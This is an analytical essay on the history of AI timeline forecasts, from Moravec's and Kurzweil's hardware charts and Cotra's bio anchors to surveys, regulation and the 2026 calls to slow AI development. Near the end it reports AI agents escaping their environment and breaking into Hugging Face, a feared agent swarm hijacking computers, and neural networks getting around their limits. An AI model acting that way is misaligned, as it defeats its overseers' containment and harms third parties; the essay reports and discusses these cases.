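Cotra assumed that AI software would use computing about ten times less efficiently than the brain, which raised the requirement to 10¹⁶. She based this penalty partly on comparisons between engineering and biology, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting in Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. This is a weakness because the penalty was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

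A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. By Moravec's method, the hardware problem would have been over, at least for anyone with a supercomputer. But a neural network has to work through an enormous number of examples before it is any use. Cotra imagined a network with 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, and used scaling laws to estimate its training compute at

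H × 10³⁰ FLOP

where H depends on how long the system must act before it learns how well it did. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) A program that predicts the next word finds out immediately, while one that runs a company might wait years. Nobody knew which case general intelligence resembles, so Cotra used three values of H, each a thousand times the last. She also made three estimates from biology.

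| Basis of the estimate | Training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, quick feedback | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, slow feedback | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human upbringing: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of evolution: 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome, slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |

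The weights add up to 90 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. In her forecast, transformative AI becomes affordable once the largest budget covers the cost of the training run.

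This filled the biggest gap in Moravec's forecast, but it added several more numbers that nobody could measure. The lowest and highest requirements differ by seventeen powers of ten. Alexander noticed that four of the six bases still gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the dates already given in surveys and on forecasting sites. When he changed several weights and growth rates to ones he preferred, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

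Exponential growth explains much of this stability, as it did for Kurzweil's brain estimate. At Cotra's rates, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about eight years, but an error in the growth rates can shift it much more.

### Does an AI need 20 watts?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that the whole approach is hopeless, using an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and then with Open Philanthropy. He says that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at that level of knowledge. There are good charts only for the first. The brain provides a single data point about the third, and it was produced by evolution, which worked nothing like an AI laboratory.

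Yudkowsky's best analogy compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we find the computation comparison more persuasive only because we understand it less. For example, a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things at once that a chip could do one after another.

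Yudkowsky also tested the model on the past. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. He found that absurd, because researchers in 2006 had barely started to train networks more than a few layers deep. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Its makers had no standard way to improve a single model by giving it that much computing.

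This also partly excuses Moravec. In 1988 programmers wrote chess programs and ran them, perhaps after a little tuning, so a forecaster had little reason to think that training a program would take billions of times as much computation as running it. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters in 2020 should expect surprises of the same size.

Cotra replied in the comments that her estimate for a given year assumes a good team with a vast budget and two to five years to work out how to spend it. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier by using significantly more computing. Her answer makes the model more reasonable but harder to test, since nobody ever gave a team that budget.

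Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the estimate as a rough upper bound. He argued that once someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will build it that way or more cheaply. As for the 20 watts, he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power, and if they had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thought computing met roughly the same conditions. This is a good answer, and it relies mostly on the measured link between computing and performance rather than on the brain.

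Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-bound argument, which holds only if the brute-force method works. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at around the level people expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond that, so Karnofsky's bet looks better than Yudkowsky's on this point, although companies also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which makes this an imperfect test.

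Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, defended the emphasis on hardware. He wrote that computing had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Paul Christiano used some evidence from chess to compare hardware with software. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing by far more than a factor of 1,000. But software matters more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs can't reach that level on any practical amount of hardware. So hardware matters more for reaching an old standard cheaply, but Yudkowsky cared about reaching new standards, where software matters more.

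The argument had practical stakes. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky later charged that badly reasoned timelines had controlled funding.

### The input that went most wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. By 2026 most forecasters expected AI to match people well before 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asked how a model with such good premises could be about twenty years too late. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from much larger training runs and stay fairly smooth.

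He relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it against figures from Epoch AI. The key quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox got 10.7-fold.

A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 10³³ requires growth by ten powers of ten:

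10 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 18 years

10 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10 years

Counting from 2020, the slower rate gives 2038 and the faster one gives 2030. Cotra's actual median was later than 2038, partly because her budgets grew more slowly after 2025 and some of her requirements were much larger. Davidson's model also gave 2030 when Crox put the new rates into it.

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing. They didn't account for companies training models for longer, which made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. Their largest error by far was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year, while in Crox's figures efficiency tripled each year.

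Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing required halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on general AI than on one benchmark. This adjustment explains only part of the error, because a halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain each year. The fastest halving time in Christiano's summary of Grace's survey was 13 months, or a 1.9-fold annual gain. A forecaster who took the best older evidence at face value would still have fallen well short of threefold a year. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

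Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had noticed a related problem earlier. The model treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed values, which made its range of likely dates too narrow. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Alexander concludes that correcting one input would have brought the forecast very close. This conclusion is a little early, because Crox's figures include projections of what companies plan to do, and nobody can score a forecast for 2030 until then.

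*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) also denies that Cotra just had bad luck with one number. Multiplying rough guesses works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. The errors then partly cancel, so five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of about two usually give an answer within a factor of five. But more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution estimate happened in nematode worms, whose nervous systems had no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander says the highest and lowest estimates cancel out and leave the sensible middle one, but in that case Cotra could have used the middle one alone, in a much simpler model.

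They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's surprise has arrived. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer. According to the reply to Alexander, this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, but Alexander thinks it is too small to count. The change made training compute a poorer guide to ability, but the systems are still large neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data, as Cotra assumed.

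### What $1,000 buys now

The older forecasts are easier to score, because they named a speed, a price and a date. A good test is the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999. It has 21,760 arithmetic units that run at about 2.41 billion ticks a second. Each can do a multiplication and an addition per tick, which counts as two FLOP:

21,760 × 2.41 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

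That is about 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000 for 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven decimal digits. AI programs can often use much less precise numbers, and the card has special circuits for them. At 4 bits, which allow only sixteen values, its rated speed is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, or 8.4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000.

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Due | Card's result at 32 bits | Card's result at 4 bits |
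|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2030 | 5 times the forecast | 84 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | About half | 8 times |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 | 1/380 | 1/24 |
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 1/1,900 | 1/120 |

Moravec did very well. He gave his 1998 prices in 1997 dollars, and US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the card's list price is about what he meant by $1,000. The card matches his forecast of 10¹⁴ for that price almost exactly, with several years of the decade left. His other 1988 forecast, of 10¹³ for $10 million before 2010, came true about six years early with Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster.

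Some of this success depends on treating an instruction as equal to a FLOP. Moravec measured ordinary processors, which can do something different at every step, while a graphics card gets its speed by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. A good desktop processor might have 16 cores, run at 5 billion ticks a second and complete three instructions per tick:

16 × 5 × 10⁹ × 3 = 2.4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second

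This is about 400 times too slow. The card is probably the fairer comparison, because Moravec based his brain estimate on the retina, which, like the card, applies a few simple operations to a million points at once. But real programs rarely reach a card's rated speed, shops have often charged well over the list price, and the buyer still needs a computer to put the card in. Moravec also thought a brain held about 100 million megabytes, roughly 3,000 times the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

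Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was too high at any precision. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 that year did roughly 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second at 32 bits, 1,500 times less than he had forecast, and at 4 bits it still fell short by a factor of 120. His 2005 formula predicted the card's 32-bit value for money for about 2016 and its 4-bit value for about 2020. The 4-bit column is the more favorable test of that formula, since he assumed that simple neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

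Exponential growth continued, but the doubling time did not shrink as Kurzweil had predicted. The formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. The card's 32-bit figure in 2025 is 21,000 times higher, which is 14.3 doublings in 25 years, or one every 21 months. That is close to the 19 months that Nordhaus found for 1940 to 2001.

### A good date for the wrong machine

Moravec's success with hardware came at roughly the time when AI became very capable, which makes it tempting to credit his reasoning as well. But nobody could have built today's models on the computer he described. The training run for Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second it would last

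5 × 10²⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds

or about 160,000 years. Even the factory computer that Moravec imagined, a thousand times as powerful, would need 160 years.

Companies got there by buying an enormous amount of hardware. A billion dollars' worth of RTX 5090 cards at list price, running for 100 days at a third of their rated speed, would do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cheap computing was therefore a cause of modern AI, and Moravec was right to watch its price. But his chart left out budgets, and the mark for the human brain, which he used to date his forecast, played no direct role in the models' development.

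The date is also weak evidence for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. If the estimate had been a hundred times higher or lower, his forecast would have moved by about 13 years at a two-year doubling time, and many people would still call it roughly right. Moravec had spent decades trying to give robots the senses of animals, whereas the models that now write software and prove theorems learned mostly from text.

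Karnofsky defended Moravec on different grounds. He thought a forecast made decades ahead should be judged against what other people believed at the time. Most people then thought AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about, so he found Moravec's forecast impressive. His argument supports paying attention to the charts in 1988, when there was little better to go on, but it doesn't show that the crossing point meant anything.

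The general record of AI predictions is a reason for caution. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed forecasts of when AI would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the dates were widely scattered and didn't converge, and that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which AI's founders set out their plans, would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, but it was wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers disliked, foresaw the field's difficulties much better.

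Armstrong and colleagues trust models more than expert judgement, and they count Moore's law as a highly successful model. But it extends a pattern without explaining the cause, so they suggest testing it by asking whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently. They think Moore's law passes, since it is hard to find a plausible event that would have broken the pattern without destroying technological civilization.

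Moravec's crossing point does much worse on the same test. If researchers had taken another fifteen years to learn how to train deep networks, or investors had refused to pay for billion-dollar training runs, a $1,000 computer might still have reached 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s without anything like today's AI existing.

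## 2018 to 2026: what made AI risk credible

If the early charts persuaded few people because nobody had measured how computing power turns into general ability, opinion should have moved once researchers published such measurements. OpenAI published its compute series in May 2018, Kaplan's group its scaling laws in January 2020, and METR its time horizons in March 2025. OpenAI also released three language models that caught people's attention: GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. These dates are far enough apart to show the rough order of events, though not always their causes.

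Some prominent people worried about AI risk before any of this and didn't need a measured link to persuade them. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk from October 2016 about Bostrom's book, names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires" among those who found the book's argument persuasive.

### Researchers moved the date but not the odds

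The best record of what AI researchers believed comes from surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely such machines were to have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Replies | Year with a 50 percent chance | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
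|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

When the 2022 survey closed, about four months before ChatGPT came out, researchers had known about the scaling laws for two and a half years and about GPT-3 for two. Yet the forecast date had moved by only one year since 2016. It moved by thirteen years over the next fourteen months. ChatGPT, which people could use themselves, was the only important series in the table's second interval.

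The median probability that surveyed experts gave to disaster never changed. In the 2016 survey, the typical respondent already gave a 1 in 20 chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is a very large risk by the standards of any other industry. That estimate predates every data series that OpenAI and METR published. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in an extract published in Nautilus, took the survey's forecast date for human-level AI as a sign that experts already thought such AI would more likely than not arrive within a century.

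Support for safety research is the only measure that rose when the series could have been the cause. But GPT-3 and several books on AI risk also appeared in those years, and the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

All of these figures are uncertain. Most of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted didn't reply, and the answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the team also asked a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and got 2116 instead of 2047. A thirteen-year shift in the answers to one wording is good evidence that researchers changed their minds, but it doesn't reliably predict when anything will happen.

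### The public reacted once and then stopped

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, and was 51 percent a year later and 50 percent in June 2025.

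From 2023 to 2025, the best time horizon on METR's chart rose from a few minutes to about an hour, and METR published the chart. Neither seems to have affected the answers to Pew's question. That question asks about daily life rather than catastrophe, so it is only a rough measure of concern about AI risk, but if people were following the trend lines, the answers would probably have shifted by at least a point or two.

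Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noticed the same mismatch. He wrote in January 2026 that talk of AI doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that the mood had since swung towards opportunity, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The mood swung back during 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that voters in November's midterm elections sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". The fears Stanton lists range from extinction to unemployment and cyberattacks, so voters were unhappy about much more than the kind of risk that Vinge or Bostrom had in mind.

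### What converts say persuaded them

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told The New York Times he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had become frightened because GPT-4 knew hundreds of times as much as any one person, even though the largest language models had, by his estimate, no more than a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that these models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain's. They can also run as many copies that pool what each has learned, which people can't do. His reasoning differed from that of the early charts, in which Moravec had expected machines to rival people when their hardware caught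 up with the brain.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked companies to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He wrote soon afterwards that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or a few decades away. He had known the arguments about AI risk for some time, and in an essay that August he suggested that he had kept them at a distance partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. A podcast episode, *EP 5*, which features interviews with Bengio and Hinton, also dates their alarm to the months after ChatGPT's release.

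Douglas Hofstadter is perhaps the most useful case, because he had tested an earlier model and been unimpressed. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 didn't understand what it was saying. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had been arguing about Kurzweil's and Moravec's curves since 2000, but he said the speed of the defeats, from chess and Go to translation and then conversation, had caught him off guard.

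The AI researcher Albanie generalizes this in *Reflections on 2025*. He thinks nobody adopts the view that computing drives intelligence by hearing others discuss it, and that people have to be "viscerally shocked" by what scale does in a field they know too well to be easily impressed.

For Albanie that field was computer vision. He spent months at Oxford designing clever network architectures, but in early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its makers had trained it with vastly more computing power. He found out only afterwards that Moravec had made the argument in 1976. He has since watched many senior engineers go through the same thing, mostly in 2025, when AI began to fix their code.

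These are recollections, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. A dramatic encounter also makes a better story than a slow accumulation of evidence. Still, none of the four accounts attributes the change to a scaling law or a compute chart, and the survey dates independently support this. Hinton and Bengio almost certainly knew about both.

### People who believed the lines

A smaller group was persuaded by the trend itself. Amodei has said that at Baidu in 2014 and 2015 he varied the size of speech-recognition networks, the amount of data and the length of training, and found that increasing each one kept improving the results. He later wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with nine others. Four of the ten, including Kaplan and McCandlish, helped to found Anthropic in 2021.

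Even so, Amodei's concern about risk didn't start with the scaling laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's dangers "as early as 2016". He seems to have learned from the scaling laws how soon the problem would matter, much as Vinge and Joy had from the hardware charts.

Amodei also uses the newer series in that way. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that powerful AI might be only a year or two away and cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the point without a chart, saying that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code the big AI companies use.

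Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took extrapolation furthest in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He combined the growth in computing and in algorithmic efficiency, each roughly threefold a year, and projected the result forward. The scale on the side of his graph equated GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler.

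This is a hardware chart like Moravec's, but its scale is labeled with children instead of animals. The labels are better grounded than his, because people could give GPT-4 a high school exam, while nobody could test a 1-MIPS computer on everything an insect does in its life. The top of the scale is again a level that no machine had reached. The essay's readers had been using ChatGPT for eighteen months.

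### Governments borrowed the unit

The US and the EU have both used training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can contest this presumption, and regulators can consider other factors, such as test results and numbers of users. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the EU's rule is still in place.

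A compute threshold has a real practical advantage. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Scaling laws supply the reason for expecting the bigger model to be more capable. The trouble is that the threshold stays still while algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Crox used to score Cotra's forecast, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would three years later need

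10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and would fall well below even the EU's line.

The series supplied the unit used in these laws, but it probably wasn't the reason for them. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, came out more than a year after the scaling laws and had no special rules for general-purpose models. European lawmakers added the threshold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The Associated Press reported that Biden, who signed the American order, had been struck by AI-made images of himself and a demonstration of voice cloning, and that he grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.

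The second International AI Safety Report, which an international panel under Bengio published in February 2026, cites both trends and demonstrations. The trends include the growing length of programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete. Among the demonstrations are gold-medal scores at the mathematics Olympiad and cases in which criminals had used AI in cyberattacks. The report treats the trend data as evidence about risk, but its readers were governments that had already agreed to commission it at a summit in November 2023.

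By the summer of 2026, American officials were acting on what particular models had been shown to do, without needing to rely on computing-power charts. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

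### The summer of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from late July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading companies.

According to the letter, the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter rests on this expectation and contains no chart, figure or incident. Good described the feedback from automated AI research in 1965, and Yudkowsky summed it as a series in 1996. The people now predicting it, unlike Good and Yudkowsky, do the jobs that would be automated.

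Zvi also quotes eight signers on their reasons. Three mention how fast AI is progressing, and one says that "recent events" showed a need for more work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. None of the eight cites METR. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher, describes a trend of sorts that he saw in his own work. He writes that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder to find.

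In one of the recent events, which became public shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, and that existing fears inside the company "turned concrete" with the break-in.

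The hack changed Zvi's mind about what to do. He had worried about extinction for years, but writes that until the hack he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its problems first. It is less clear how much the hack contributed to the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum to "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities".

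In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) identifies the Hugging Face hack as the incident that motivated it. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

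This argument combines an incident, which is evidence of what badly aligned agents will try, with a trend, which indicates how much more capable the next ones will be. Neither would be worth much alone, because a break-in by a weak system is only a nuisance, and machines could become more capable while remaining perfectly obedient. Forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s could not have made the argument in this form because they had no incident to extrapolate from. The argument doesn't show that Amodei's remedy is right, and Downes isn't sure that the proposed measures address the danger.

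Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace overall. He justifies the urgency in general terms, writing that "everything is happening faster" and that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". Governments have moved a little in the same direction. Amodei notes that a White House accord with the industry recommended a similar use of outside evaluators, and that the United States had taken steps to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

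### Was a proof missing?

In April 2026, a journalist had arranged to interview Moravec after his almost two decades of public silence. Gwern, the pseudonymous author of an influential 2020 essay on scaling, drew up a list of questions with the help of AI models, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026). On the early charts, Gwern asks why hardly anyone had believed that computing would turn into intelligence, and whether Moravec had underplayed an important fact or "some experiment or proof" had been missing.

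The obvious explanation for why AI risk became credible is that researchers measured the link between computing power and capability. A reader of *Mind Children* could accept every point on its price curve and still want a graph showing that a general-purpose system improves with more computing power. Moravec had only chess, which was too narrow, and a handful of vision programs. If people were waiting for such a graph, the scaling laws should have persuaded them to take AI risk seriously.

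The graphs of prediction error did persuade some people who could act on them. GPT-3 was a bet on scale, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor. Among researchers in general, though, the expected date of human-level AI moved by only a year. People who could spend money on scale found the graphs convincing enough, while nearly everyone else waited for the product. The graphs also didn't measure danger, so anyone they convinced had as much reason to invest as to worry, and many did both.

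### Nothing to look at

A simpler explanation is that people believe in capable machines when they see one. In 1988 the most advanced robots had trouble crossing a room, so it was easy to dismiss the claim that their successors would replace humanity.

ChatGPT is the strongest evidence for this. Its release hardly shows on a compute chart, because the model behind it was closely related to ones that OpenAI had been selling to software developers for months. But now anybody could talk to it for free, and that was when opinion shifted. Selman's colleagues on the AAAI panel had also waited until perception worked before they changed their minds, and Albanie's afternoon in the park fits the same pattern.

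Only some demonstrations of AI make its risks credible. Deep Blue was as impressive as anything in its day, but it could only play chess. GPT-3 was general but so erratic that Hofstadter could make it talk nonsense within minutes. Some people remain unconvinced by any demonstration. In an interview in October 2026, after the summer's incidents, the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan was still arguing that the "doomers" are wrong (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

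### Authors who welcomed the outcome

Moravec told people that machines would replace them and that this was good, which was a very poor way to raise an alarm. Readers who believed him and shared his enthusiasm had no reason to worry, while those who found the prospect revolting had a good excuse to stop reading.

In Platt's 1995 Wired profile of Moravec, excerpted in Elon University's archive of old predictions, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum calls *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and a reviewer accuses Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". Moravec predicted in the same profile that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots, and that the machines would eventually eliminate us gently and remember us kindly. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) still presents Moravec and Kurzweil as the source of a techno-utopian dream.

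But sober authors who used the same trend did little better. Vinge warned that humanity might die out, and Joy was famous, respectable and frightened, but neither got governments to act. Enthusiasm also doesn't seem to hurt anyone's credibility now. Amodei's September essay opens with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would have fit in a book by Kurzweil, and people took the warning that followed seriously. The tone of the early books probably affected what readers thought the forecast was about, but it's less likely to have been why they disbelieved it.

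### Forty years away

Even a convinced reader in 1988 had little reason to act urgently. A danger expected in 2028 could be left to other people, and any precautions would have been for machines whose design nobody knew.

The predicted date for human-level robots also failed to get closer. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that *Mind Children* had put them forty years away and that Moravec still did ten years later, then asked whether the date would keep receding, as it had for fusion power. Moravec advised patience and replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away, a prediction that has held up less well than his hardware forecast.

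The distant date better explains why people felt little urgency than why they didn't believe in the risk. The researchers of 2016 also expected to wait forty-five years, yet almost half of them wanted more work on safety, and Musk and others were already funding it. As the expected date came closer, people considered different kinds of action. Hinton and Bengio both went public when their own estimates shortened, and the 2026 letter is about something its signers expected soon.

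### A profession with other plans

Gwern's list includes a sharper version of the last explanation, which is that believing Moravec in 1988 meant believing that the leaders of symbolic AI, the cognitive scientists and the philosophers of mind were all wrong. A layman who asked the experts would have heard that intelligence depends on finding the right theory and that bigger computers were irrelevant. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) admits that he missed the power of Hinton's approach when Hinton explained it to him in person, and wonders whether Hinton saw it either.

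This explains the neglect of hardware well, but it explains the neglect of danger less well. Hinton and Bengio had no stake in symbolic AI, and had spent their careers on neural networks against the profession's advice. They accepted that scale mattered years before most people did, yet they didn't become alarmed until 2023.

Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the April interview, describes Moravec at 77 as retired, ill and spending much of the day chatting with ChatGPT. He thinks AI is broadly following the course he projected. He says he wrote the books mainly because he disagreed with McCarthy, and he is reluctant to take credit for foresight because he thinks people sometimes just get lucky.

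Moravec was wrong not to take neural networks seriously. Hinton was developing them at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s while Moravec worked there, but to Moravec they looked like a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and expect planes to land. Huxiu notes that others had used much the same reasoning against Moravec.

That mistake may also help explain why the early forecasts sounded so calm. Moravec had assumed that programmers would write every nuance of a machine's motives, so people would at least choose what their successors were like. Neural networks instead learn their behaviour from data, and he has noticed how often they get around the limits placed on them. He now doubts that anyone will be able to control them. He expects people to have to make way for them regardless, saying that no species lasts forever.
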